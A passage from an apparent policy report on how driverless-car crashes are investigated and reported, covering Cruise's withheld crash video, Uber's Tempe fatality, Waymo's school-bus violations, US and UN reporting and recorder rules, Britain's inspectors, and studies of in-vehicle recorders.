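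Employees also told Quinn Emanuel that the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, had declined to see the video. A commission analyst, Dilgassa (2023), declared under penalty of perjury that nobody had offered it to her and that it arrived on 19 October in response to her request for data. Both accounts could be true if Cruise offered the video to someone else at the commission.

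Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise commissioned to investigate, found poor leadership and bad judgement but no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Its lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but none of the regulators. Ten months after the firm reported its findings, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. Cruise made the admission in a deal with prosecutors, so it does not establish what each employee intended, but it is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding.

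The event recorder worked in this case. An NHTSA official told Cruise on 13 October that the agency had learned of the dragging from the video. The DMV learned of it from another government agency. If Cruise had answered to only one regulator, and that regulator had relied on the briefing and the written reports, the omission might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What the omission cost

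| Who acted | Why | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Public safety and missing information | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Information withheld for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | A false record | $500,000 and a three-year agreement |

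The California Public Utilities Commission began its case in December 2023 with the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to show why it should not be sanctioned. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the resulting payment was the maximum allowed, at $7,500 a day. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, set the federal penalty and its conditions. Prosecutors can still pursue the criminal charge if Cruise breaks its agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

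The payments total about $2.1 million, and all of them were for the incomplete account, not for dragging the woman. Cruise responded to the technical failure by recalling all 950 of its cars a month after the crash to update their software, Newsday reported.

Losing the permits was much more serious for Cruise than the fines, because it could no longer carry passengers in California without a driver. It then suspended driverless operations nationwide. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing cost and competition. A regulator that can withdraw a permit has more power over a wealthy company than one that can only impose fines of this size.

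### The death in Tempe

Five years before the Cruise crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB determines probable causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

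Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the software's behaviour from the car's logs. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict where she was going. The software's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross the road outside a marked crossing.

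The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then waited one second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. The car travelled about 18 metres in that second. Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving.

A camera inside the car showed the safety driver repeatedly looking down, and her phone records showed she had been streaming a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks and supervised its drivers poorly, and had done too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

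Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The criminal outcome resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although the driver did have a duty to watch the road. The NTSB gave a fuller account because it examined staffing, supervision and design decisions that the car did not record.

### Waymo, school buses and a child

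Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, came under investigation for driving past school buses that had stopped for children, which is illegal in Texas. By January 2026, Austin's school district had counted about two dozen cases in which a Waymo car failed to fully slow or stop, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The company said none involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

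One case shows how a remote operator can undo a car's correct decision. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a remote operator in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports this sequence as a preliminary finding and does not give a probable cause.

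The preliminary findings do not explain why the remote operator gave the wrong answer. An unclear picture, a delay or carelessness would each need a different remedy. The bus had its own cameras, so investigators had evidence of the traffic that did not come from Waymo.

Waymo had already recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December 2025 because of the school-bus problem. The car in the January case stopped at first, so that case does not prove that the update failed. But another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin on 25 March, and the NTSB added that incident to its investigation, Talk1370 reported.

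Five human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January. School Bus Fleet, citing local officials, reports that human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations in Austin that school year. This is not enough to support Waymo's claim to be safer, because there are far more human drivers. A fair comparison would need to account for how often each group met a stopped bus.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the agency began its own school-bus inquiry in October 2025 after seeing a news story about a Waymo car in Atlanta. There was no crash, so a crash report could not have prompted the inquiry.

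Waymo reported on 23 January 2026 that one of its cars had hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation five days later because of that report, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The regulator learns of collisions through the reporting duty but has to find out about near misses in other ways.

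### The American crash-reporting order

NHTSA first issued its crash-reporting order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named companies and covers crashes involving driverless cars or cars whose driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash is covered only if the system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when it ended.

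| What happened on a public road | When the report is due |
|---|---|
| Someone died, went to hospital for treatment, or was struck while walking, cycling or otherwise outside a car; or an airbag opened | Within five days of the company learning of it |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle after a crash involving a driverless car | Within five days |
| A less serious driverless-car crash caused more than about $1,000 of damage | By the 15th of the next month |
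| A driverless car caused less damage, but hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month |
| The company learned important new facts about a crash in the five-day group | By the 15th of the next month |

A company's deadline for reporting a crash starts when it learns of the crash, even if its only source is an unverified customer complaint or news report. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

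Under an earlier version of the reporting rules, Cruise's first report was due within one day. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the 2025 changes as a significant easing of some duties. The new five-day deadline gives a company more time to check its data but delays the regulator. A longer deadline would have made little difference to Cruise's omission of the dragging, since many employees knew about it within hours.

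The order is due to end in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it. In 2026, NHTSA sought three more years of approval to collect the reports (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*). Consumer Reports supported the proposal in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* and called mandatory reporting essential to oversight.

The main dispute about the public data is over redaction. NHTSA publishes most of each report but lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative. Tesla marked the narratives of its early robotaxi crashes confidential, while Waymo's were largely public. Tesla has argued that disclosure would help its competitors. Some technical details may deserve protection, but redacting a whole narrative could also hide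 the fact that a car had dragged someone. The current order requires companies to mark the specific words they consider confidential, so a claim over an entire narrative should need a strong justification.

The order does not require companies to report **miles driven**, so the data is a poor guide to which company is safer. For example, a fleet with 40 crashes in 20 million miles has four times as many crashes as a fleet with 10 in 1 million miles, but only a fifth of the crash rate (2 per million miles compared with 10). Waymo publishes its mileage, but not every company does. After the San Francisco crash, NHTSA required Cruise to report its mileage by postcode every 90 days, so the regulator evidently considers the information useful and possible to collect.

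Even the counts require caution, because companies have sometimes classified driver-assistance systems as driverless ones and vice versa, according to NHTSA. The data is better suited to finding patterns that may point to a defect, which NHTSA gives as its purpose in a 2026 statement.

### Storage rules in UN regulations

The American order requires a report but does not specify what a car must record. UN Regulation 157 specifies this for cars that can keep themselves in a lane while a driver remains ready to take over. Countries that apply the regulation can require these cars to have a *data storage system for automated driving*.

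The system stores an entry when the automation switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. It also records serious failures and manoeuvres meant to bring the car to a safe stop. Each entry contains the date, the time, the software version and, where appropriate, the reason. The car must hold at least 2,500 entries, which is intended to cover six months of use. The data must survive a severe crash and be protected against tampering, but the regulation does not require anyone outside the company to hold a hash of the data.

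These entries mainly help establish whether the person or the car was driving. They would reveal little about the Cruise crash. Their time stamps need to be accurate only to within a second, and the taxi braked a quarter of a second before impact. An entry might show that the taxi detected a collision and began to pull over, but not that the software had located the woman incorrectly. Establishing that required the camera images and the internal tracking data.

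UN Regulation 160 covers a separate crash recorder, which stores speed, braking and similar measurements from the last five seconds before an impact. The recorder would have captured the taxi's approach in more detail. Neither regulation requires the full sensor record that Exponent used, so investigators of a similar crash elsewhere may depend on what the company chose to keep.

### Britain's inspectors

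Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary appoints inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving cars that the government has authorised. They can enter premises, take evidence and question people. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risks, and the Act expressly excludes establishing blame or liability.

The inspectors resemble the NTSB in this respect, but specialise in automated vehicles. They could look for the same design fault across several companies' cars, or investigate an incident that injured nobody.

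The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold required information. The penalty is heavier when someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. In a case like Cruise's, an inspector could investigate why the car moved while the regulator pursued the missing information.

The British government aims to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how often the inspectors will investigate or whether companies will follow their recommendations.

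### Whether recorders reduce accidents

Investigators can use a recorder after a crash, but supporters also hope that people will behave more carefully if they know one is running. The best-known evidence on this comes from vehicle fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands. Wouters and Bos (2000), in *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders*, compared seven groups of vehicles fitted with recorders to similar groups without them. The study covered 840 vehicles, 270 of them with recorders, and 1,836 accidents.

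The comparison vehicles matter because accident rates change for many reasons, such as weather or traffic. Suppose accidents in a fleet with recorders fall from 50 to 36 a year, while those in a similar fleet without them fall from 50 to 45. The estimated effect of the recorders is

1 − (36/50) / (45/50) = 1 − 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.20,

or a 20 per cent reduction. Looking only at the first fleet would have suggested 28 per cent.

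Wouters and Bos estimated an average reduction of about 20 per cent, but the results varied greatly between fleets. The researchers matched the groups instead of assigning recorders at random. Managers who agree to install recorders may also be making other safety changes, and matching cannot fully correct for those.

Later studies suggest that how managers use the recordings matters more than the recorder itself. In *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations*, Hickman and Hanowski (2011) first recorded drivers at two American trucking companies for four weeks without giving them feedback. When managers began using the videos to coach drivers, risky events per mile fell by 38 per cent at one company and 52 per cent at the other. The study had no comparison group, and it mostly counted events such as hard braking rather than crashes.

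Bell and colleagues (2017) included a comparison group in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers*. Warning lights in the cab did not significantly reduce risky driving on their own, but lights combined with coaching from a supervisor did. A recorder that nobody reviews is therefore unlikely to prevent many accidents.

### Why the results may not apply to robot makers

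A truck driver can respond to a recorder the same day by slowing down or leaving more space, but a robot's software behaves the same with or without one until an engineer changes it. A recorder on a robot helps only if the company's managers review the recordings, find the fault and pay for a repair.

Recordings also create different incentives for drivers and robot makers. A driver may lose a job over one bad recording, while a robot maker can weigh the cost of a fix against the chance of a lawsuit, and its lawyers can influence which parts of a recording outsiders see. Cruise knew that its taxi had recorded the whole crash from several cameras, but it still did not give a full account. Regulators could demand the video, which limited how long the omission could last.

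The effect on makers could also be larger than on drivers, because a software update can remove a fault from thousands of machines, while coaching changes one person's habits, perhaps temporarily. But someone has to recognise the fault from a few recordings, and the update has to work. The Austin incidents after Waymo's recall are a reason not to assume that it will.

The fleet studies apply more directly to people who work with robots. A remote operator who responds to a driverless car's requests for guidance, or triggers a humanoid's kick at a public show, is in much the same position as a truck driver. Recording each command and reviewing mistakes with a supervisor could plausibly improve operators' work.

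No comparable trial on robot makers appears to exist. Researchers could run one by introducing recorders and a weekly review of near misses at different times in several hospitals that use the same delivery robot. Outside observers would need to count near misses the same way before and after each introduction, because otherwise the recorders would reveal more incidents and make safety appear to get worse.

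### What other robots lack

Investigators of a car crash begin with several advantages that they would not have with most other robots.

| | Driverless taxi in the US | Hospital delivery robot or hired humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Number plate and vehicle identification number | Usually only the maker's serial number; some Chinese humanoids have a public code |
| Duty to report an injury to a bystander | Applies to named companies on public roads | Depends on the country, the type of product and who was hurt |
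| Independent investigator | The NTSB can choose to investigate | Usually none with a specific duty to investigate robots |

**Registration** lets an investigator connect a machine to the company responsible for it and to other machines with the same software. NHTSA could list about 3,000 Waymo cars in its inquiries because they shared one driving system. If a rented humanoid robot hurts someone at a mall, the rental firm may be the only company that knows which other malls have used that robot or the same software version.

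A reporting duty for other robots, modeled on the car order, could require a short report whenever a robot strikes a member of the public, and a faster one when the injury is more serious. Regulators would need to exclude trivial contact, such as a vacuum touching its owner's foot. They would also need operating hours to avoid repeating the problem of the missing mileage. Given the school-bus cases, regulators could also ask for reports of certain near misses, such as when a heavy robot comes closer to a person than its minimum separation distance without stopping.

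An independent investigator is harder to provide because robots range from lawnmowers to surgical arms, and a specialist in cars may know little about how a humanoid robot balances. An existing safety agency could do this with a small permanent team and hire specialists for individual cases. It would not need to examine every collision, since the NTSB has produced useful findings by selecting a few, including school-bus incidents in which nobody was hurt.
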